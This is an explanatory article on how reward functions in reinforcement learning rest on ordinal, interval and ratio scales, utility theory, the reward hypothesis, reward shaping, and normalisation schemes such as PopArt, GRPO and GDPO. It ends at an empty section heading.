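# Specifying reward functions and the numerical scales they depend on

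## Rewards, utilities and types of numerical scale

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Engineers use the method to train game players, robots and language models, and in each case somebody has to supply the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves it to the user to define rewards that will encourage the desired behaviour. A designer usually knows which of two outcomes is better, but choosing a reward also means deciding how much better. Psychologists, economists and philosophers had worked on that problem for decades before anyone trained a machine this way.

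### Reward, return and policy in a small task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a practice task from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent (the learning system) starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four cells wide and three cells high, and moves one cell at a time. The goal is in the top right corner, a fire is in the cell directly below it, and a wall blocks one cell in the middle row. Entering the goal brings a reward of +1, entering the fire brings −1, and either ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task). All other steps bring 0.

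The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted where the task calls for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The shortest route to the goal takes five moves, so the +1 arrives after four steps of delay and the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A detour of nine moves gives a return of about 0.43. Walking straight into the fire takes four moves and gives about −0.73, and wandering forever gives 0. With a discount factor of 1, both routes to the goal would give a return of 1, so the agent would have no incentive to take the shorter one.

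A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, which here means a direction for every cell. Abel and colleagues make the floor slippery, so with probability 0.35 the agent moves at right angles to the direction it chose. One policy can therefore produce many episodes. The policy's value is its expected return, which is the average return over those episodes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value.

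Suppose the agent is in the cell between the wall and the fire. If it heads up, towards the goal, it slips into the fire 17.5% of the time. If it pushes against the wall, it can only slip up or down, so it never enters the fire, but it wastes many steps waiting to slip upwards. Which policy is better depends on how much worse the fire is than the delay, so knowing only that the fire is worse is not enough to choose between them.

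### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for describing what information numbers convey comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). The paper responded to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured and had failed to agree. Stevens argued that the committee was really disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and he classified the resulting scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they convey.

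Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale. Only their order carries information, so replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 500 would lose nothing. The positions do not show whether the winner was ahead by a fraction of a second or by a minute.

Celsius temperature is an interval scale, which means that differences are comparable but the zero point and the unit are conventions. The steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios do change, so 20°C cannot be called twice as hot as 10°C when the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying every value by 1.8 and adding 32. This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies values by any positive number and adds any constant.

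Length is measured on a ratio scale. Its zero is fixed and only the unit can change, so a four-metre plank is still twice as long as a two-metre plank when both are measured in feet.

Stevens derived from this the rule that averaging requires an interval scale, since an average of ordinal numbers is wrong to the extent that the real gaps between them are unequal. He conceded that psychologists averaged ordinal scores all the time and often learned something. Statisticians have disputed the rule ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software revived the typology without answering the early criticisms or taking account of later work in data analysis. They object to using the typology to choose statistics. The argument about rewards depends only on the arithmetical fact that some comparisons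 still hold when the numbers are changed and others do not.

The type of scale matters for rewards because an agent that maximises expected return is taking averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how averaging can mislead when the numbers are only ordinal. One gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order counts, the 5 can be relabelled as 10 without changing the ranking of the four outcomes. The second average then rises to 5, and the second gamble looks better.

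The same thing happens in the grid. Ignoring discounting, suppose the agent can either stand still, which is worth 0, or take a gamble that reaches the goal 82.5% of the time and the fire 17.5% of the time. With the fire at −1, the gamble is worth 0.65 and the agent should take it. With the fire at −10, it is worth about −0.93 and the agent should stand still. Both reward functions rank the goal above standing still and standing still above the fire, so a ranking alone does not determine what the agent should do when outcomes are uncertain.

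### How gambles yield an interval scale

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to use a person's choices to measure the distances between outcomes that a ranking leaves out. The method sets the worst outcome under consideration at 0 and the best at 100. For any outcome B in between, the person chooses between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The person takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, the indifference point, the two options are equally attractive. If that point is 70%, the gamble is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and so is B. This number is B's utility. Someone else could rank the outcomes the same way but give up B only for a 95% chance of the best outcome, and B's utility for that person would be 95.

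The calculation assumes that people value a gamble at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences, their axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a coin flip between A and C is at least as good as the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
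- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. In other words, an indifference point always exists.

Their theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles as the person does. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, because the endpoints 0 and 100 were arbitrary. If the worst outcome were −1 and the best +1, the same 70% indifference point would put B at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. Expected values are rescaled in the same way as the outcomes, so no choice between gambles changes. Other transformations do not have this property. For example, squaring the original numbers gives 0, 4,900 and 10,000. The gamble is then worth 7,000 on average and B only 4,900, which contradicts the person's indifference. The preferences therefore fix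 the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, so B is seven tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best on any valid scale.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so it does not allow comparisons between people. Two people may both place B at 70 even though one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that their numbers cannot be added or compared without further assumptions.

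All four axioms have critics. Completeness requires a rational person to be able to compare any two outcomes, but it is doubtful that they must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people deny this, yet they would accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

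The best-known problem, which the economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953, concerns the independence axiom. In the encyclopedia's version, most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble on 100 lottery tickets that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second. Independence requires people to ignore those tickets, so no assignment of utilities can reproduce both preferences. Some theorists conclude that the people are irrational and others that the axiom is too strong. Either way, anyone who elicits utilities through gambles can expect some answers that fit no utility function.

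### The reward hypothesis and its limits

Utilities in this sense belong to whole outcomes, whereas a reward function assigns a number at each step. It is a further claim that sums of these numbers can express whatever a designer might want. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made that claim in 2004. Known as the reward hypothesis, it is the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single received number.

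In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what must be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are full sequences of what the agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. If the preference obeys the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward at each step could be the change in utility. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it would then take unlimited memory. Practitioners instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

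For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Take two possible futures and put the same step in front of both. The strength of preference between them must then shrink by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the added step alone. That factor is the discount. The theorem is that a preference meets all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ give every history a utility of the form

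u(step, then rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(rest),

with the empty history at 0. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a γ of 1 covers total and average reward, and a γ that keeps dropping to 0 splits experience into episodes.

The rewards in this theorem are unique only up to a positive multiplier, a tighter restriction than the one on utilities. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the preference, because longer histories add the constant more times. By Stevens's test, step rewards therefore form a ratio scale, while the utilities of whole outcomes form an interval scale. The zero of a reward function is thus part of the specification, and it also affects how the agent learns.

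A year earlier, Abel and colleagues had examined the hypothesis by looking for tasks that no Markov reward can express. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories, and they found inexpressible tasks of each kind. One is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. It is easiest to see why a task can be inexpressible with two situations and two actions, when the designer wants the agent to use each action exactly once. If "left then right" and "right then left" are both optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each situation. "Left then left" is then optimal too, although the designer wanted to exclude it.

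Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all of the environments some sets had no matching reward function. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became more unlike one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. On the slippery grid, they used it to build a reward for two very cautious policies that push against the wall beside the fire. Agents trained on that reward quickly learned one of these policies, while agents trained on the usual +1 and −1 settled on slightly different behaviour because those rewards express a somewhat different task.

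The two papers are compatible. Abel and colleagues let a designer pick out policies in any way at all, whereas Bowling and colleagues count only preferences about what happens, and they show that the use-each-action-once task breaks their fifth axiom. Other goals fail too:

- Goals with a constraint can break independence. Imagine a taxi that must earn as much as it can while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 8; plan B earns 9 and uses 12, so A wins because B is over budget. Now mix each plan half and half with a plan that earns nothing and uses 4. Both mixtures are within budget, and the one containing B earns more.
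- Goals that penalise variation can break the fifth axiom. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If steadiness matters enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, and a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot make it do so. Recording the earlier payoff as part of the current situation repairs this case.
- Values that resist comparison break completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can encode only goals in which everything is comparable and shares a common measure.

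One response is to give the agent several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some list of rewards singles out that set. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressiveness requires giving up at least one axiom. They also answer evidence like Allais's by arguing that people's erratic behaviour in pursuing goals does not show that the goals are incoherent. This defends the theorem but is less help to an engineer who has only the behaviour to work from.

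### Where reward numbers come from

The theorems show that suitable numbers exist when a preference is well behaved, and the algorithms that construct these numbers assume the preference is already known. In practice, the numbers come from one of four sources.

A designer can choose the rewards directly, as with the +1 and −1 in the grid. This is quick and works best when the task has an obvious success and failure, but choosing a reward value for a scuffed wall is much harder.

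Rewards can come from people's judgements. People compare outcomes, rate them or demonstrate what they want, and a statistical procedure finds rewards that would explain their responses. The indifference point is the oldest version of this method. The type of scale then depends on the question asked and on the assumptions used to turn responses into numbers.

A committee can agree on the numbers in a reward function, for example by fixing how many points to deduct for each grade of injury. Agreement makes the numbers public and stable, but separate tests are needed to show whether they measure anything.

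The numbers in a reward function can also come from measurement. The energy a delivery robot uses has a unit and a true zero, and a second meter can check the first. The designer must still decide how much the energy matters, because a ratio scale of energy doesn't measure that. The last few watt-hours before the battery dies may be worth far more than the first few.

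## How the zero point and size of rewards affect learning

Two reward functions can contain different numbers and still have the same best policy, so an ideal optimiser, which always finds the policy with the highest expected return, would behave identically under both. But real training methods learn in small steps from limited samples, and many balance the reward against other terms, so a change that leaves the best policy the same can still determine whether a system learns at all.

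### Rescaling and constant shifts

Doubling every reward in a task doubles the return of every episode. The expected return of every policy also doubles, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds for any positive multiplier, with or without discounting.

Adding a constant to every step's reward is riskier because it can change which choice is best. Suppose an agent at the entrance of a maze can leave in one step for a reward of 0, or walk to a goal in ten steps, receiving −1 for each step plus 5 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, the totals are 0 and −5, so the agent should leave. If the designer adds 1 to every step's reward, perhaps to get rid of the negative numbers, leaving gives 1 and walking gives 10 × 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent should walk. Any constant above 5/9 has this effect, because walking takes nine more steps than leaving and its original total is 5 lower.

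The −1 penalized the agent for taking time, and the shift removed that penalty. A larger shift would have rewarded the agent for taking longer.

In some tasks, adding a constant to every reward does not change how policies rank. If every episode has the same number of steps, every policy gains the same total. If episodes never end and the discount factor γ is below 1, a constant c adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. The ranking also stays the same for a language model that receives one reward per finished response, because each response gets the constant once, but adding a positive constant for every word would favour long responses.

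### Potential-based shaping

Besides constants, designers often want to add rewards for progress, because an agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task may wander for a long time before it finds any reward to learn from. Adding these rewards is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle on a short row of positions. Each step forwards or backwards has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal from the last position has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward step. A forward step now earns 2 and a backward step still earns −1, so a rider gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in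 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

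R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and a is the action. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward step still brings a bonus of 3, but a backward step now brings a penalty of 3, so a round trip gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

The method works because the added terms cancel when they are summed over an episode. Over three steps, with the discount applied, they are

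[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), leaving only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This is a telescoping sum, and after n steps it leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the first term is 0. If it never ends and γ is below 1, the first term approaches 0. Either way, shaping lowers the return by Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The returns of all policies fall by the same amount, so their order and the gaps between them don't change.

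In the maze, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, so it is −10 at the entrance and 0 at the goal. The state outside the maze also has potential 0. Each step of the walk now gives a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, and the whole walk yields 5. Leaving yields 0 + 0 − (−10) = 10. Both totals have risen by 10, so leaving is still ahead by 5. The constant shift also added 1 to each walking step, but it added only 1 to the leaving step, where 10 was needed to preserve the difference between the totals.

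The potential of the final states is easy to get wrong. If the designer gives the outside of the maze a potential of −10, reasoning that the agent is no nearer the goal there, leaving earns a return of 0 and the walk still earns 5, so the agent's choice switches again, this time to the walk.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policies are optimal.

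Within this family, the choice of potential affects only how quickly the agent learns. The ideal potential for a state is the best expected return available from it. As Klassen points out, every state would then have an optimal value of 0 after shaping, which is easy to learn. Nobody knows those values in advance, but a rough estimate can help. One of the original experiments used a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, an estimate of the expected return from that state. In simple methods that store one value per state and action, shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value.

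### What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

The same results limit what an observer can infer. If several reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no amount of watching can show which one the agent is following. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward partially identifiable. They worked out what different kinds of evidence leave open even when the observer has unlimited data:

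| What the observer knows | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often the agent takes each action, when the odds depend on value by a known rule | Potential-based shaping, and how reward is split among the possible results of an action |
| Choices between complete episodes, with a known pattern of errors | Shaping that adds one constant to every return |
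| Choices between gambles over complete episodes | Shaping that adds one constant to every return, and the unit |

In every case, the rewards for steps that can never happen also remain open.

An agent that behaves perfectly reveals the least about the size of its rewards. If the floor isn't slippery, it would walk round a fire whether the penalty for touching it was 1 or 1,000. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, provided it makes them in a regular pattern. The usual assumption is a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(A/T), where A is the action's advantage (its expected return minus that of the best action) and T is a temperature that sets how random the agent is. Mistakes that lose more return are then rarer, so an observer can use their frequencies to infer how much return each one loses. If the observer knows T, this fixes even the unit of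 the reward, but otherwise the unit remains unknown, because doubling the rewards and the temperature together produces identical behaviour.

When a rater who never errs compares episodes, the comparisons likewise give only an order, which is not enough for choosing under uncertainty. If the rater errs more often on close calls, the error rates also show how far apart the episodes are in value. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the errors following the assumed formula, and they add that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or softmax.

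The last row of the table matches von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with returns in the role of utilities. The row also allows shaping, whereas Bowling and colleagues find that step rewards are unique up to a positive multiplier. The results differ because Bowling and colleagues consider preferences over histories of any length, including unfinished ones, where the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish. Preferences between unfinished histories can therefore reveal a shaping term that is undetectable from complete episodes.

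Much of this ambiguity is harmless if we only want the best policy in the same environment, but it becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to the left room or the right room. Rewards of 0 for left and 10 for right average 5, and so do 10 and 0, or 5 and 5, so an agent behaves the same way under all three. If someone then repairs the door so that it always leads left, going through it is worth 0, 10 or 5, and we can't tell which from the agent's old behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in the old environment could imply any value for actions whose effects have changed. This applies when rewards may depend on where an action leads, as in their model.

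### The penalty for departing from a reference model

Changing the unit of reward doesn't change which behaviour maximises expected return. The unit does matter in language-model training when, as is often the case, the objective also penalises the new model for drifting away from the model it started from, called the reference model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. To compute the KL divergence, divide each response's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the new model's responses. The divergence is 0 when the models are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence.

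The penalty is common in RLHF, where the reward comes from a reward model trained on human judgements. The reward model's training data contains responses like those of the reference model, so its scores become less reliable as the new model's responses become less like those.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form. For one prompt, write π(y) for the new model's probability of response y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, and R(y) for the reward. The objective is the sum over all responses of

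π(y) × [R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β π(y) × log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] ).

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z turns these products into probabilities, so define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of 0 only when π equals π\*. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, which is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β).

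For two responses, this means training multiplies their odds under the reference model by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. With β at 1 and a gap of 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If the reference model found the two responses equally likely, the trained model produces the better one in 88% of the cases where it produces either. Doubling all rewards makes the gap 4 and the factor e⁴, or about 55, which raises that share to 98%. The same change of unit didn't affect the best policy in the maze, but here it makes the trained model more extreme.

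Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that suits one reward model may be far too strict or too loose for another with a different spread of scores. The zero point has no effect, because a constant added to every response's reward cancels when the odds are computed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues drop the penalty in their own work, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. They reason that such a checker remains valid however far the model drifts. With β at 0, the unit of reward can in theory be chosen freely again.

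### Clipping and adaptive normalisation

In practice the unit of reward can still matter because of how neural networks learn. Many reinforcement learning systems train a network to predict returns. The training procedure compares each prediction with a target computed from the observed rewards, then adjusts the network in proportion to the error and to a setting called the step size. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed that in ordinary training the updates to a network's last layer grow in proportion to the targets, while the updates to earlier layers grow in proportion to the square of the targets. Doubling the rewards therefore quadruples the updates to the earlier layers. A step size that works for rewards around 1 may ruin the network's predictions when rewards are around 1,000.

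Reward scale was a practical obstacle for DQN, the DeepMind system that learned a wide range of Atari video games in 2015 using the same settings for all of them. Scores differ enormously between those games, so its designers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to +1. Unlike multiplying rewards by a positive constant, clipping can change the task. It has no effect in Pong, where rewards never leave that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600. Clipping turns both into 1, so the agent maximises how often it scores instead of how many points it gets.

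PopArt, the alternative that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, rescales the learning targets while keeping different values distinct. It subtracts a running mean from each target and divides the result by a running standard deviation. The network learns to predict these normalised values, and multiplying its output by the standard deviation and adding the mean gives the prediction in the original scale.

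The running statistics keep changing, which changes the prediction that a given output stands for. Suppose the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 10, and the network outputs 2 for some situation, so its actual prediction is 10 + 10 × 2 = 30. If large rewards elsewhere then move the mean to 20 and the standard deviation to 40, the same output would stand for 20 + 40 × 2 = 100, although nothing new has happened in that situation. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer whenever the statistics change. Here the output becomes 0.25, so the prediction is still 20 + 40 × 0.25 = 30. The name is short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

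To test whether the correction matters, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary ones, with 65,535 appearing once every 1,000 examples. Plain training needed such a small step size to handle the outlier that it learned little between outliers. Rescaling without the correction learned faster, but its errors rose sharply after each outlier. PopArt did much better than either.

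Across 95% of 57 Atari games, the typical size of an update varied by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, just under ten thousand with clipping, and less than a hundred with PopArt. PopArt without clipping scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, and its score rose. In Time Pilot, the more faithful reward led to a lower score. The PopArt agent rushed to shoot a valuable mothership and advance a level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and earned more in the long run. Both agents discounted so heavily that they looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead, and the mothership was attractive over that horizon.

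*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later extended the method to one agent playing many games. In its experiments, the running mean passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. Agents trained on raw rewards without PopArt learned nothing on at least half of the games.

The zero point can also slow learning. A new network usually predicts values near 0, which is a poor start if every step brings a large penalty. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes an Atari game like this, where an agent could need 500 million frames before its average prediction was accurate.

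Normalisation does not always solve the problem. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested the standard algorithm A2C on the simple game Catch with the rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 and 1,000, which does not change the best way to play. Over 12 runs per setting, A2C scored 0.99 at the ordinary scale and close to 0, about what random play earns, at the other two. Adding PopArt, a normalisation method, raised the score at 1,000 to 0.996, but at 0.001 the agent still played no better than chance.

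### How GRPO normalises scores

Normalisation is now also routine in training language models to reason. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes several responses to the same question and each receives a reward. The method then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

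Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. Earlier methods estimated the expected reward with a second network, which takes a lot of memory and compute for large language models. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

If a group of two responses has scores of 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.51, the mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, but the advantages are the same. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases.) A complete failure and a complete success therefore produce the same update as two nearly identical answers. If the gap of 0.01 is only noise in the rater's scores, the model learns from it as strongly as it would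 from a real difference between failure and success.

GRPO is thus unaffected by any positive affine transformation of the rewards for a question. This keeps an awkward choice of zero or unit from affecting training, but it also removes information about how much is at stake in each question. When a group has three or more responses, the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards stay the same, so scores of 0, 0.1 and 1 still put the second response near the first.

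Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. Suppose the model writes 16 responses and a checker gives each a 0 or a 1. If eight are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and dividing by it multiplies them by about 4. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions gain weight that the designer didn't choose to give them. The older practice of dividing by one standard deviation for a whole batch of questions scales all the advantages by the same factor.

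### Removing the division by spread

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. It also stops dividing by the length of each response, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones by spreading the penalty over more words.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the rewards had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while maintaining reasoning performance. Because the experiment removed division by the standard deviation and division by response length at the same time, it cannot show what removing the first contributed. The change in length is what one would expect from removing the second.

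*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a cleaner test, in which only the division by the standard deviation changed. The models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and those trained with the division generally ended up worse. This evidence comes from a single kind of puzzle, and the division had the opposite effect in an experiment with two rewards.

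### Normalising each reward separately

Language-model trainers often reward several things at once, such as a correct answer and a tidy format. The simple approach is to add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. The reward with the largest spread then dominates, even if the designer meant them all to count equally.

The total reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and w₁ and w₂ are their objective weights. Subtracting the mean leaves w₁ times the deviation of r₁ from its own mean, plus w₂ times the deviation of r₂ from its own mean. Each reward's influence is therefore its weight times its spread. Dividing the total by a common standard deviation scales both parts equally, so it cannot correct an imbalance between them.

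The following example uses reward ranges from an experiment on tool calling, in which a language model has to call outside programs correctly. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. The four responses are invented, one for each combination of extreme values.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantages computed separately, then added |
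|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, right format | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Right call, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong call, right format | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong call, wrong format | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.15 | −2 |

When GRPO computes the advantage from the total reward, fixing the call raises the advantage by 1.97 and fixing the format raises it by 0.33. This six-to-one ratio matches the ratio of the two rewards' ranges. When each reward is normalised first, as in the last column, each correction raises the advantage by 2.

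Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed this second procedure, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, in *GDPO*. It normalises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by any weights and adds them up. It then normalises the sums over the whole batch, which stops the advantages from growing as designers add more rewards. Training occasionally failed when the team left out this last step.

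Liu, Dong and colleagues' main argument for GDPO is that GRPO erases differences between combinations of rewards. With two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1, GRPO produces the same pair of advantages for totals of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2, although a response that meets both goals should be reinforced more strongly than one that meets a single goal. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large in the second case. Liu, Dong and colleagues also expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages to three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but with equal weights the advantages are zero because the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

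In the tool-calling experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method five times and tested it on a public benchmark:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division made the model much worse at following the required format. The ranges of the rewards may explain why. When all the responses to a question are equally correct, GRPO's division scales up the differences in their format rewards, so the model sometimes gets a strong training signal about format alone. Without the division, that signal stays small compared with the signal from differences in correctness on other questions. GDPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO was modest, and with a 3-billion-parameter model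 it shrank to 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

A second experiment rewarded models for solving mathematical problems correctly and for keeping responses to at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On problems from AIME, a demanding school competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. GDPO had no accuracy advantage for a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, where the model reached 94.1% with GRPO and 93.9% with GDPO.

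Other groups soon adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to improve prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. *Decomposer* (2026), which turns music notation into programs, cites the dominance of high-variance rewards as one reason for using it. Adoption is weaker evidence for the method than a controlled comparison, and all the comparisons above come from its inventors.

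Normalising each reward separately also changes their relative weighting. In the table of four responses, a right call in the wrong format ties with a wrong call in the right format. A designer who chose the range from −3 to 3 because correctness mattered six times as much would lose that emphasis and have to restore it through the weights. The relative weighting also varies between questions, since it depends on how much the responses to each question differ. If all the responses to a question score between 0.50 and 0.51 for one reward, that narrow band counts as much as the full range of another.

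Lowering the weight on one reward may not make a model prioritize another. Liu, Dong and colleagues wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to focus on getting answers right, so they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong responses barely changed until the weight reached 0.25. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving the problem, and in a similar run with a smaller model, nearly all responses met the length limit within about 100 of the 500 training steps. Once every response to a question earns the length reward, that reward no longer varies between responses, so it contributes nothing to learning at any weight.

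Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on the new reward then steadily loosened the limit on length, as the designers had intended.

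## Setting reward values by hand

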